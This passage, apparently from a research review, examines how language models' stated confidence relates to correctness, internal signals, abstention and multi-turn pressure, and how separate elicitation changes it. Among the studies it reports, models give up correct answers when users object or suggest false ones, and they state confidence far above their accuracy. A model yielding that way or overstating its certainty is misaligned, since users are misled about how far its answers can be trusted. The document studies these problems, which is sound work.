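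Weakening the top ten components improved calibration on complete question sets. For Llama on one set of factual questions, moderate steering cut the ECE from 0.570 to 0.063. Replacing the components' outputs with an average cut it further, to 0.018, but gave a worse Brier score than moderate steering (0.161 against 0.146). Stated confidence had probably become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the components carry some useful information as well as inflating confidence. Zhao and colleagues found a similar set of components in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but tested no larger models.

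### When the model computes its confidence

Experiments on a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, give a less extreme picture. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model works out its confidence when someone asks for it or earlier. The experiments focused on the line break straight after the answer, before the model has read the request for a rating. Steering at that point changed the rating, as did copying in activations from another question that the model had rated higher or lower.

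They also blocked the model's access to parts of the text while it produced the rating. With a short prompt, blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. The model had apparently already evaluated its answer and retrieved the result when asked for a rating.

Steering at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the rating, and six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings. This supports the idea that answering and rating are separate processes. But the rating process does evaluate the answer with some success, since the ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, not far below the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

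The same study gives a reason for caution about probes, because the researchers could read confidence and correctness from activations at positions where steering had no effect on the rating. Miao and Ungar steered their models along the stated-confidence direction, not the accuracy direction, so the models may not use the accuracy signal they found at all when reporting confidence.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

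A model's stated confidence could reflect something real, even if poorly calibrated, if it predicts what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, calculated from token probabilities, predicted its later abstentions much better than the difficulty of the questions did. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction further in all four models, even though it was worse than the token-based measure at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

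To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction built from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The direction clearly controls abstention, but it may not represent confidence, because a direction that only made the abstain option less attractive could have had the same effect.

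A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible intermediate causes, also attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in the rule the model applies. But the first quantity includes the probability of abstaining, so it is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. The analysis also assumes that there are no unmeasured factors. The steering used confidence from token probabilities, so it is not evidence that the stated confidence drives the choice.

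### Acting against the stated figure

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of seven models and compared it with what they did in a separate conversation. In one test, a model gave the probability of a future event, then saw a prediction market's probability for the same event and placed a bet. A model that puts an event at 80% when the market puts it at 60% should bet that it will happen. No model bet on the side implied by its own confidence in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Six of the seven had consistently picked the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin, so most of them could do the task.

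Learning from the market price can explain smaller bets, but it does not readily explain bets against the model's own forecast. A model that starts at 80% and moves towards the market's 60% should still bet on the same side unless it moves all the way to 60%.

In another test, the models could use a search tool that always gave correct answers, and the prompt told them to use it only if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate, and for Mistral's stated confidence it was close to zero. In a third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The models were somewhat more likely to keep answers they were more confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open ones. Pal and colleagues measured confidence in this test from token probabilities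 and repeated samples, so the results are not evidence about stated confidence.

Better calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17, a very rough estimate because it comes from seven models. Pal and colleagues think it plausible either that their ways of measuring confidence miss the belief the model acts on, or that the model has no stable belief. In both cases the stated confidence is a poor guide to how the model will act, but only the second explanation fits the claim that there is no single belief to report.

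A model's self-ratings can also be informative without improving its decisions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that most models' ratings better distinguished questions they could answer from those they couldn't when the models considered more than confidence, such as the effort a task would need. For some models, the better ratings did not lead to better decisions about when to abstain.

### A noisy reading of the same information?

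In many tests, models state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones more often than chance would predict, as Gemma 3 27B did, so stated confidence has some connection to correctness. Critics of the separate-behaviour view can therefore argue that a model has one estimate of whether it is right but reports it badly, with noise and using only a few round numbers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, defend a view of this kind, which they call a lossy channel. They compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models. On individual questions the correlation averaged only 0.135, so one measure explained less than 2% of the variation in the other. But much of the weakness came from bunching in the stated scores. A model that reports 9 out of 10 for nearly every answer can't show which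 answers are more reliable, even if that information exists inside it. Models whose stated scores varied more tended to show a stronger correlation.

Further training made the bunching worse. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, often had both kinds of confidence near the top of the scale. Their stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.287, against 0.191 for the models before this training. The study is correlational, so it can't show whether the two kinds of confidence have a common source. Token probabilities are also an imperfect measure of the information a model has, so a weak correlation could come from errors in either measure.

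Kumaran (2026) tried to answer the objection directly in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using eight models, some with more than 200 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For confidence from token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

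That difference alone does not refute the critics. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. The forecast is purely an estimate of rain, yet it predicts the umbrella perfectly and the rain imperfectly. Kumaran makes the same point in general terms, and therefore subtracted the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder predicted the choice to abstain (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that if the remainder were only noise in the reading of a single estimate, it should have predicted neither.

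This rules out noise that arises only when the model writes the figure, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary mistake. A model that wrongly dates the Tay Bridge collapse to 1881 might report 95% confidence and also choose to give that answer to the user. The mistake raises the figure and affects the choice without making the answer more likely to be correct. Unless the token probabilities reflect the same mistake, it will produce the pattern that Kumaran found. The finished answer was also in the model's input both when it rated the answer and when it made the choice, whereas the token probabilities came from when it was producing the answer.

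Kumaran accepts that stated confidence contains some information about correctness but concludes that it mainly reflects a model's tendency to keep its answer. The evidence fits this better than the stronger claim that stated confidence is completely separate from correctness.

Probes in Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. Just after the model answered, and before any mention of abstaining, one probe predicted whether it would later choose to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly orthogonal. But the model's choice depends on its own workings, while correctness also depends on facts it may not have learned, so the choice should be easier to predict from activations whether or not stated confidence is a separate behaviour.

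Steering provides stronger evidence. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4 and removed everything it had in common with the direction for token-based confidence. Steering along the remainder still changed how often the model abstained, mainly by making it abstain more. Kumaran did not try this in Gemma 3 27B because the two directions were too similar there (cosine of about 0.80). How separate the two directions are evidently varies between models, even within one family.

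Above-chance ranking doesn't prove a single estimate either, since two separate processes could both respond to how familiar a question looks. A more direct test would be to steer a model along its accuracy direction and record whether its stated confidence changes accordingly. If it does, stated confidence draws on the accuracy signal, even if noisily. If stated confidence doesn't change, even though steering has changed other behaviour that depends on the accuracy signal, the case for separate processes becomes much stronger. Almost all these experiments measured confidence without pressure, although Tran has followed four signals through conversations, so researchers would then need to repeat the test while a user presses the model.

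## Does confidence rise with evidence or only with more conversation?

The three views predict different responses to a follow-up that contains no information. If conversation inflates certainty, stated confidence should rise. If models mainly yield to pressure, confidence should stay the same after a neutral message. After a message that expresses doubt, either confidence should fall or the answer should change. If stated confidence is a separate behaviour, it could rise or fall, and other measures of confidence need not change with it.

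To compare these predictions, researchers can hold the question fixed and vary only the next message. They add a useful clue to one copy of the conversation and a placebo, a message of similar length with no useful information, to another. Any rise in confidence after the placebo must come from something other than new evidence.

### Clues and placebo clues

In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Caiqi Zhang and colleagues ran this test with two guessing games. In one, a model guesses an object from yes-or-no clues, and in the other it guesses a city from clues such as its continent and climate. The clues came from recorded games, so every model saw the same ones. One placebo was the question "Does the city have people living in it?" with the answer "Yes".

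They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models with five measures of confidence. Two were the confidence the model stated, either immediately or after step-by-step analysis. The others were P(True), self-consistency (how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly) and P(Sufficient), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the clues are enough to establish its answer. Testing four models with five measures on two games gave 40 comparisons. Real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 of them and placebos in 18, but most of the placebo changes were decreases.

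The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The row for stated confidence combines both versions.

| Measure | Object game, real clue | Object game, placebo | City game, real clue | City game, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | +3.0 | −1.3 | +4.0 | −0.1 |
| Self-consistency | +1.7 | +0.8 | +9.8 | −1.8 |
| P(True) | +0.5 | −3.9 | +14.1 | +5.6 |
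| P(Sufficient) | +12.5 | −3.9 | +3.6 | −10.7 |

The two largest rises after a placebo were both in P(True) on the city game, 11.75 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 14.61 for Qwen2.5 72B. A real clue raised the Llama model's P(True) by 9.69 points, so the placebo, which contained no information, had at least as much effect. For the Qwen model, a real clue added 29.27 points, about twice as much as the placebo.

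Stated confidence changed significantly after a placebo in only three of 16 comparisons, rising once and falling twice. These results from Zhang and colleagues give little support to their warning that longer conversations can raise stated confidence. Stated confidence didn't respond much to real clues either, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell by 9.29 points after a real clue in the city game. Stated confidence was also far too high before the extra exchange. Llama 3.1 8B reported about 88% confidence on average in the city game, where it was right about 15% of the time.

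P(Sufficient) tracked information best. It rose after real clues in seven of eight cases and fell after placebos in seven of eight. The exception among the real clues was Qwen2.5 72B in the city game, where P(Sufficient) fell by 12.98 points after a real clue and by 11.80 after a placebo. By Bayes' rule, the figure should have stayed the same after a placebo, because the earlier clues were still in the conversation. Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 14.27% to 2.97%, yet Zhang and colleagues count the falls after placebos as a strength. P(Sufficient) also differs slightly in meaning from the other measures, because a guess can be right even when the clues don't rule out other cities.

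The researchers also gave the models the same clues as a short summary instead of a conversation. Accuracy differed by less than a point on average, but stated confidence in the city game fell from 87% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 70B. Changing the format alone moved these figures more than a real clue usually did.

### Evidence, earlier estimates and unrelated text

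More recent models also respond to evidence, but by different amounts. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tracks the probability that models give to the true outcome as they read up to 16 pieces of evidence about a hypothesis. The evidence multiplied the odds of the true outcome by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning and by about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5, which moved least. Those changes would raise a probability of 50% to 73% and 58%, respectively. How much a model should move depends on how strong the evidence is, so the smaller change isn't necessarily worse.

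In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3 8B for the chance that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt included the model's previous estimate. Neutral information left the estimate unchanged, and redundant information moved it by 0.74 points on average. Measurements showing that the patient's breathing was getting better or worse moved it by about 12 to 45 points.

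Zeng and Zhang then kept the medical evidence fixed and changed only the previous estimate. Raising the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 points. Warning the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated reduced its influence only slightly. The experiment measured estimates of a patient's risk rather than confidence in an answer. But an earlier confidence figure left in the conversation could have a similar influence, which would make stated confidence look steadier.

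Unrelated text can have the opposite effect. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put passages from Shakespeare or an unrelated problem before the question a model had to solve. The models' reasoning became up to 74% shorter, mostly because they checked less after finding a first answer. They also gave the maximum confidence rating more often. In one test, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens of a model's reasoning and let it continue. The model finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, and in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of unrelated text.

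This is the best evidence here that extra text can raise stated confidence without adding information. Less checking probably gives a model fewer reasons to doubt its answer. Accuracy often fell too, for example from 74.5% to 67.8% for Qwen3.5 27B on olympiad mathematics with long unrelated text. However, the effect appeared in long reasoning on hard problems, while someone who asks twice about the Tay Bridge adds only a few words.

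Researchers can also look for unjustified changes without using a placebo. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief.

Their score, β₁, should be zero for a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, because the earlier belief shouldn't predict the change. A positive score means that beliefs which start high tend to rise more than those which start low. He and colleagues found positive scores across many models, prompts and types of question, which supports the idea that reasoning often reinforces a model's starting position. But the score can't detect a general rise in confidence. If a model added seven points to every belief, the increase would appear in β₀, and β₁ would still be zero. The score also relies on a second model to infer beliefs from the text, so it doesn't measure stated confidence figures.

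### The message and the answer it contains

The guessing games used neutral follow-ups. Tran tested messages that repeat a question, agree, object or supply an answer, and kept the model's first answer the same each time. The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B, which at first got 119 of 200 trivia questions right.

| Follow-up | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards | Change in stated confidence (points) |
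|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-asking, with a request to change only if sure of a mistake | 0 | 5 | 57.0% | −10 |
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 | 55.5% | −1 |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 | 56.5% | −10 |
| Empty challenge | 12 | 71 | 30.0% | −16 |
| Correct answer, no objection | 57 | 10 | 83.0% | −8 |
| Correct answer with an objection | 65 | 15 | 84.5% | −15 |
| False answer, no objection | 1 | 77 | 21.5% | −14 |
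| False answer with an objection | 0 | 30 | 44.5% | −17 |

The model rarely corrected a wrong answer unless the user's message contained the right one. This supports Tran's conclusion that the model responds to the answer a user supplies and not to the user's attitude. But doubt alone can also change its answers, since the model abandoned 71 right answers when the user challenged it without suggesting another. The model was also poor at telling true suggestions from false ones. When the user suggested an answer without objecting to the model's, a correct suggestion fixed 70% of its wrong answers, and a false one made it abandon 65% of its right ones.

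Stated confidence fell after every message, even when the user agreed or supplied the correct answer. Tran attributes the fall to the number of turns. This is doubtful because the short request "Again, briefly" also adds a turn, yet it lowered confidence by only one point. The longer request mentions the possibility of a mistake, which may have lowered confidence, but that wouldn't explain why confidence fell just as much when the user agreed.

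The other signals moved differently on the same conversations:

| Follow-up | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-asking (longer version) | −10 | +14 | +15 | +0.7 |
| Agreement | −10 | +14 | +15 | +0.2 |
| False answer with an objection | −17 | +2 | −3 | −25.8 |
| Correct answer with an objection | −15 | +9 | +17 | −0.3 |

Re-asking raises sequence likelihood but lowers stated confidence, so the choice of measure determines whether the model appears more or less confident. Likelihood probably rises because the first answer is already in the conversation, which makes the same words easy to predict. The probe's score rose by 38 points on answers that stayed wrong after re-asking, and by 64 points when the model replaced a wrong answer with the right one a user had supplied. The score seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept or adopted,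 whether or not that answer was true.

P(True) barely changed unless a user contradicted the model. When the model gave up a correct answer for the user's false one, P(True) fell by 84.5 points on average, so it averaged at most 15.5% afterwards. The model was therefore giving answers that it rated as probably false when asked about them separately.

Calibration also depended on the confidence measure. After a false answer with an objection, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.497 to 0.375 for stated confidence but rose from 0.230 to 0.411 for likelihood. Stated confidence hadn't really improved, because it was more than 30 points below accuracy both times. It averaged 28% at first, when accuracy was 59%, and 10% afterwards, when accuracy was 44%.

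#### Results that failed on other models

Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as re-asking or agreement did in every full-size combination of model and question set that Tran kept. But stated confidence consistently fell only for Qwen2.5 7B. It rose for Phi-4 after all four main messages, and rose slightly for the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models after agreement. Llama 3 8B reported so many zeros that Tran did not trust its figures.

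The probe's output on persistent errors rose in all 24 combinations of model and question set, but that test used questions the probe had been trained on. When Tran tested it on new questions, the rise remained clear for Qwen2.5 7B and for Llama 3 8B with its answers cleaned up. The output fell for Mistral 7B and Phi-4, its change was too small to distinguish from zero for Qwen2 7B, and the result for Qwen2.5 14B depended on the message. Likelihood still rose after re-asking on all the other models Tran checked except Mistral 7B.

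Tran also registered a prediction that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but confidence fell. Most of the other results are exploratory, because Tran found them after that prediction failed. The exceptions are two later registered studies of persistent errors.

#### Errors that survive a second question

Of the 81 questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong twice, asking again through the fifth turn corrected two, and asking in a new chat corrected none. When Tran let the model abstain, it declined to answer 94% of these questions, but also 62% of those it had got right. Giving it the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

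In the registered studies of four models, every message that didn't contain an answer corrected fewer than 15% of such errors under the planned scoring. One message came close to 15% for Llama 3 8B, and reached it when a language model, rather than the planned scoring, read some of the answers.

A user who supplies the right answer already knows it, so Tran also tested sentences retrieved from documents. Sentences containing the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, compared with 2% to 12% for sentences without it. Sentences that seemed relevant but lacked the answer could be worse than no text, reducing accuracy on questions previously answered correctly from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

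### Likelihood after a challenge

Likelihood can rise even when a challenge makes an answer worse. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues responded to answers from Llama 3.1 8B with one of eight challenges. These ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to calling the answer stupid, and one suggested a different answer. In 23.7% of the conversations where likelihood rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

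That share shows that a rise in likelihood does not guarantee that the new answer is better. To judge whether likelihood is a useful warning, a reader would also need the share among conversations in which likelihood fell, which could be higher or lower.

On three question sets, the expected calibration error (ECE) for likelihood rose by 10 to 20 points from the first turn to the second. The researchers reported the best of five runs for this analysis, so a typical increase may be larger. Some of the increase came from lower accuracy, since far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

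Their proposed fix, MTCal, is a small neural network that estimates confidence from the language model's activations. To train it, the researchers grouped each turn's answers by likelihood and calculated each group's accuracy. The network learned to predict the accuracy of each answer's group, given the whole conversation. The table compares MTCal with likelihood on trivia questions. ECE@2 covers only answers after the first challenge, while the Brier scores cover all turns.

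| Model | ECE@2, likelihood | ECE@2, MTCal | Brier, likelihood | Brier, MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.264 | 0.023 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.334 | 0.031 | 0.255 | 0.212 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.155 | 0.092 | 0.159 | 0.138 |

MTCal improves ECE by a large amount but Brier score by much less, so it probably corrects the general level of confidence more than it helps to identify wrong answers. It worked nearly as well on question sets it had not been trained on, but training and testing used the same eight kinds of challenge, so it might do worse with other messages.

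MTCal also needs access to the model's activations, and it does not change the model's stated confidence. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues separately used MTCal's estimates to guide the choice of words in the model's answers, which raised first-turn accuracy by 1.3% on average.

One MTCal example shows that confidence may reasonably rise after a challenge that offers no new evidence. The model correctly named Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster and kept that answer through two such challenges. MTCal's confidence estimate rose from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75. When the model switched to Henry of Grosmont, the estimate fell to 0.44. Keeping an answer under challenge can be evidence that it is right if the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. MTCal can learn from past conversations whether the model does this.

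### Requests to elaborate

A model might become more confident when it explains its own answer, even if nobody doubts the answer. Harshavardhan registered this prediction and tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In four follow-ups, Harshavardhan asked each model to add detail, give reasons or explain its thinking, without offering new information or disagreeing.

The predicted general rise in confidence did not appear. Between the first and fifth turns, average stated confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude and rose by 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and almost all of it came from the open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by 9.4 points. On factual questions, average confidence did not change for any of the three models.

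Claude's result depends on very few conversations, since only five of the 15 questions per model were open-ended. None of those five had a single right answer, so it is unclear whether Claude should have been less confident.

The statistics are also inconsistent. For Gemini's change in confidence, the abstract gives t = 0.38 and p = 0.710, while the results give t = 1.47 and p = 0.164. Harshavardhan also reports that calibration error varied significantly across the five turns for Claude and GPT-5.2, but the published effect sizes and p-values match degrees of freedom of F(2, 12) rather than the stated F(4, 56). F(2, 12) would come from comparing three groups, and the study had three types of question, so the test may have compared those instead of the turns.

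Harshavardhan took the confidence figures from replies to one follow-up that asked what the model was most and least confident about. That follow-up appeared only once per question, so it can't have produced a figure for both the first turn and the fifth. GPT-5.2's calibration error also rose from 0.059 on the fourth turn to 0.629 on the fifth, although its average confidence barely changed over the conversation. Inconsistent scoring of the answers is a more likely cause than a change in the model. The study gives no good evidence for a general rise in confidence, but it is too small and unreliable to rule one out.

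### Why the findings conflict

Stated confidence has not risen consistently after a few neutral messages. The debaters' bets, however, rose by about ten points, and persuaded models became less confident before they changed their answers. The experiments differed in the kind of pressure, the measure of confidence, the role given to the model and how far confidence started below 100%, which could explain much of the variation in results. No study has varied all four together, so this explanation is inferred from separate experiments.

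What each turn contains probably matters more than the number of turns. Stated confidence changed little after placebo clues, which give a model no evidence for or against its answer. A model in a debate writes new arguments for its own side in each speech, which could raise its confidence even as it reads its opponent's arguments. A challenge expresses doubt about a model's answer and may lower the model's confidence or make it reverse the answer.

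Real disagreement can also be informative. All ten models in *Geometric Parrots* corrected more of their mistakes, by 9 to 35 points, when they saw other models' actual answers than when they didn't. Five of them did not measurably give up more right answers. A change in confidence after real disagreement may therefore be justified, unlike one after a placebo.

Some of the conflict between studies arises because they measured different signals. Likelihood rose after re-asking in most of Tran's models, while stated confidence fell in one model and rose in another. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues' main finding about rising confidence also concerns likelihood. Neither likelihood result shows that a user would see a higher percentage. The placebo rises of 11.75 and 14.61 points were in P(True), which users don't normally see either.

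A model's reported confidence can vary widely with how researchers ask for it. Qwen2.5 7B's average reported confidence was between 69% and 89% in the guessing games, where it was usually wrong, but only 28% on Tran's trivia questions, most of which it got right. In the games, the researchers showed the model a proposed answer and asked for its confidence in a separate prompt, while Tran had it report a figure in a field beside its answer. The questions also differed, so the wording may not be the only cause, but these averages can't both come from a stable measure of how likely the model is to be right.

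Debaters may have become more confident, while ordinary chatbots often did not, because they had a side to defend rather than a user to help. Confidence may also depend on whose answer the model is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in the same answer when it appears as the model's own reply and in the user's message. The overconfidence in its title fits the earlier finding that Gemma kept its answer more often when it could see that the answer was its own. Debaters judge a case they have just written, so both effects would raise their bets.

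High starting confidence explains some of the results near zero, because it left little room to rise. The debaters' average bet started at 73%, while the models that Harshavardhan tested were already at 98% to 100% on factual questions. In the guessing games, P(True) started above 80% for all four models in the object game, and none rose by more than about a point after a placebo. In the city game, the two models with large rises had started at 74% and 52%. But room alone isn't enough to make confidence rise. Qwen2.5 7B started at 40% and fell by four points, and Tran's version of stated confidence did not rise even though it had 72 points of room.

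## Does asking for confidence apart from the answer help?

We can't tell what asking for confidence separately from the answer does by comparing Qwen2.5 7B's confidence in the guessing games with its confidence on trivia, because the questions differed too. Other researchers have kept the questions the same and changed how they ask for confidence.

Separate elicitation means asking for confidence in a different step, context or role from the one that produced the answer. If a model's own text inflates its confidence, asking where the model can't see that text should produce a lower figure. If a user's doubts wrongly lower its confidence, asking in a way the user can't influence should prevent the drop. But if stating confidence is a behaviour separate from judging whether the answer is right, asking separately may change the figure without making it more accurate.

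Lower stated confidence isn't enough to show that asking for it separately works, since subtracting 15 points from every confidence score would also help a badly overconfident model. Asking separately is more valuable if it also improves how the scores rank answers, so that correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

### Asking before an answer exists

One option is to ask for confidence before the model has written anything:

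1. Show the model some questions and ask how many it could answer correctly, without asking for the answers.
2. Ask for the answers in a new conversation.
3. Use the estimate from step 1 as the confidence in the answers from step 2.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, use the name Answer-Free Confidence Estimation for asking a model for its confidence apart from its answer. They tested three models on high-school, college and expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the expert questions came from GPQA, a test written by people who have or are working towards doctorates. Each prompt contained ten questions, and the model estimated its score from 0 to 10.

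The table shows the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level. For the middle column, the models answered ten questions and then estimated how many they had got right.

| Model | Confidence beside each answer | Score estimate after answering | Score estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

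The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because both use a score out of ten. Leaving out the answers cut the ECE by about a quarter for GPT-4o and by almost two thirds for Claude 3 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues report a 58.4% improvement for GPT-4o over confidence beside each answer, but their table swaps the two models' averages. The individual results show improvements of 58% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 43% for GPT-4o.

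Overconfidence fell most on the expert questions. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.485 when it gave its confidence alongside each answer and 0.161 when it gave its confidence without answers. On the easiest questions, leaving out the answers often made calibration worse. Llama 3 70B got about 90% of the college biology questions right, and its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171.

GPT-4o also became underconfident on 100 questions from SimpleQA. Its average confidence fell from 87% to 25%, although it got 36% right. Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 6 points for this result, which can't be correct, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 11 points.

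A confidence estimate made before the answer can rate only the question. All ten answers in a prompt get the same figure. Asking about one question at a time would help separate easy questions from hard ones, but it would not help separate right from wrong answers to the same question. An estimate made in advance can help someone decide whether to give a model a task, but it is much less useful for judging what the model produced.

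Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after they answered each question. In nearly all settings, the confidence they gave after answering was better calibrated and better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, though usually by a modest margin. The gains were largest in mathematics, where working on a problem can reveal how hard it is.

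Kale's result is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues because the two studies collected the later confidence figure differently. Xu and colleagues compared early estimates with confidence that models gave in the same response as their answers, whereas Kale asked for the later figure in a follow-up prompt. Kale also found that the open models' early figures left out information present in their activations before the answer. Probes on those activations had an ECE 0.18 lower than the stated figures on factual questions and 0.20 lower on logic.

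Coding agents showed a different tendency in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), where three models attempted 100 programming tasks and the same models estimated the chance of success. For all three, estimates made before any code existed ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after the work. The AUROCs were 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences was statistically significant.

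Seeing a plausible solution may make a model too confident. In one case, a model estimated its chance of success at 45% before the work and 82% after seeing the finished patch, which failed. But asking early didn't prevent overconfidence. Gemini 3 Pro's early estimates averaged 99%, and it succeeded on 22% of the tasks.

### Asking in a fresh context

A figure for a particular answer has to come after that answer, but it can come from a different conversation:

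1. Get the answer in the ordinary way.
2. Copy the question and the answer into a new conversation, and leave out everything else.
3. Ask for the probability that the answer is correct.

A model asked for its confidence in a fresh context can't see any earlier objections or requests for reassurance, but it can still be overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues started each reviewer with only the task and the patched code. On average, the reviewers gave GPT's patches a 73% chance of success, but only 35% worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini, and 61% and 27% for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues didn't ask for a final estimate inside the original coding session, so we don't know whether the fresh context helped.

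*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods more directly on 99 trivia questions. Two models gave a confidence figure with each answer, then another in a second call about the same answer.

| Model | When it gave the figure | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | With the answer | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.956 |
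| DeepSeek Flash | In a second call | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | With the answer | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | In a second call | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.959 |

The second call made calibration worse for both models. DeepSeek Flash reported an average confidence of 77.6% in that call, although 90.9% of its answers were right. The questions were easy for these models, and answer-free estimates did similar harm on easy biology questions. Ranking improved for one model and got worse for the other, but one model had only nine wrong answers and the other only eight, so both changes could be due to chance.

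Self-consistency also uses fresh contexts, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight.

### Presenting the answer as someone else's

Chat software labels each part of a conversation as the user's or the model's. A tester can therefore change who seems to have given an answer without changing the answer:

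1. Put the question and the answer together in a user message.
2. Call it "the answer", not "your answer".
3. Ask how likely it is to be correct.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares this with the usual setup, where the answer appears as the model's own reply. The table shows how many percentage points higher average confidence on MMLU was in the usual setup.

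| Measure | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 | +7.6 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +11.2 |
| Seven verbal levels, from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +22.2 |

The "up to 26%" figure is an average across models on the verbal scale, and the effect varied widely between models. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

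Presenting the answer as the user's also lowered the open models' average ECE, by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for the verbal scale. The design partly explains these large gains. The researchers showed each model all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and a calibrated model's confidence would have averaged 25%. Almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have improved calibration. The results on mathematics problems without options are therefore more convincing. The same change lowered the average ECE on those problems by 0.08 to 0.14, depending on the measure.

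The researchers did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the change helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also changed the wording when they moved the answer, and either change could have contributed to the effect.

They argue that deference to users can't explain the result, because deference would make models more confident in a user's answer. But their user message presented the answer as part of a quiz question, not as the user's opinion. A message such as "I'm sure it was 1881" might well raise a model's confidence in 1881, so the message should present the answer neutrally.

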